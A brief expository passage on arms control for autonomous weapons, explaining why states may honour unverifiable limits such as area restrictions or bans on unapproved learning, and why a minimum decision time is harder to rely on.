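States may still obey some limits that nobody can check, because their commanders have other reasons to want them. An area limit protects friendly ships outside the area, and a ban on unapproved learning keeps the weapon predictable for its own side. A minimum decision time is much harder to rely on, because it slows a military down in every engagement, and an enemy that secretly ignored it would gain an advantage with little risk of discovery.
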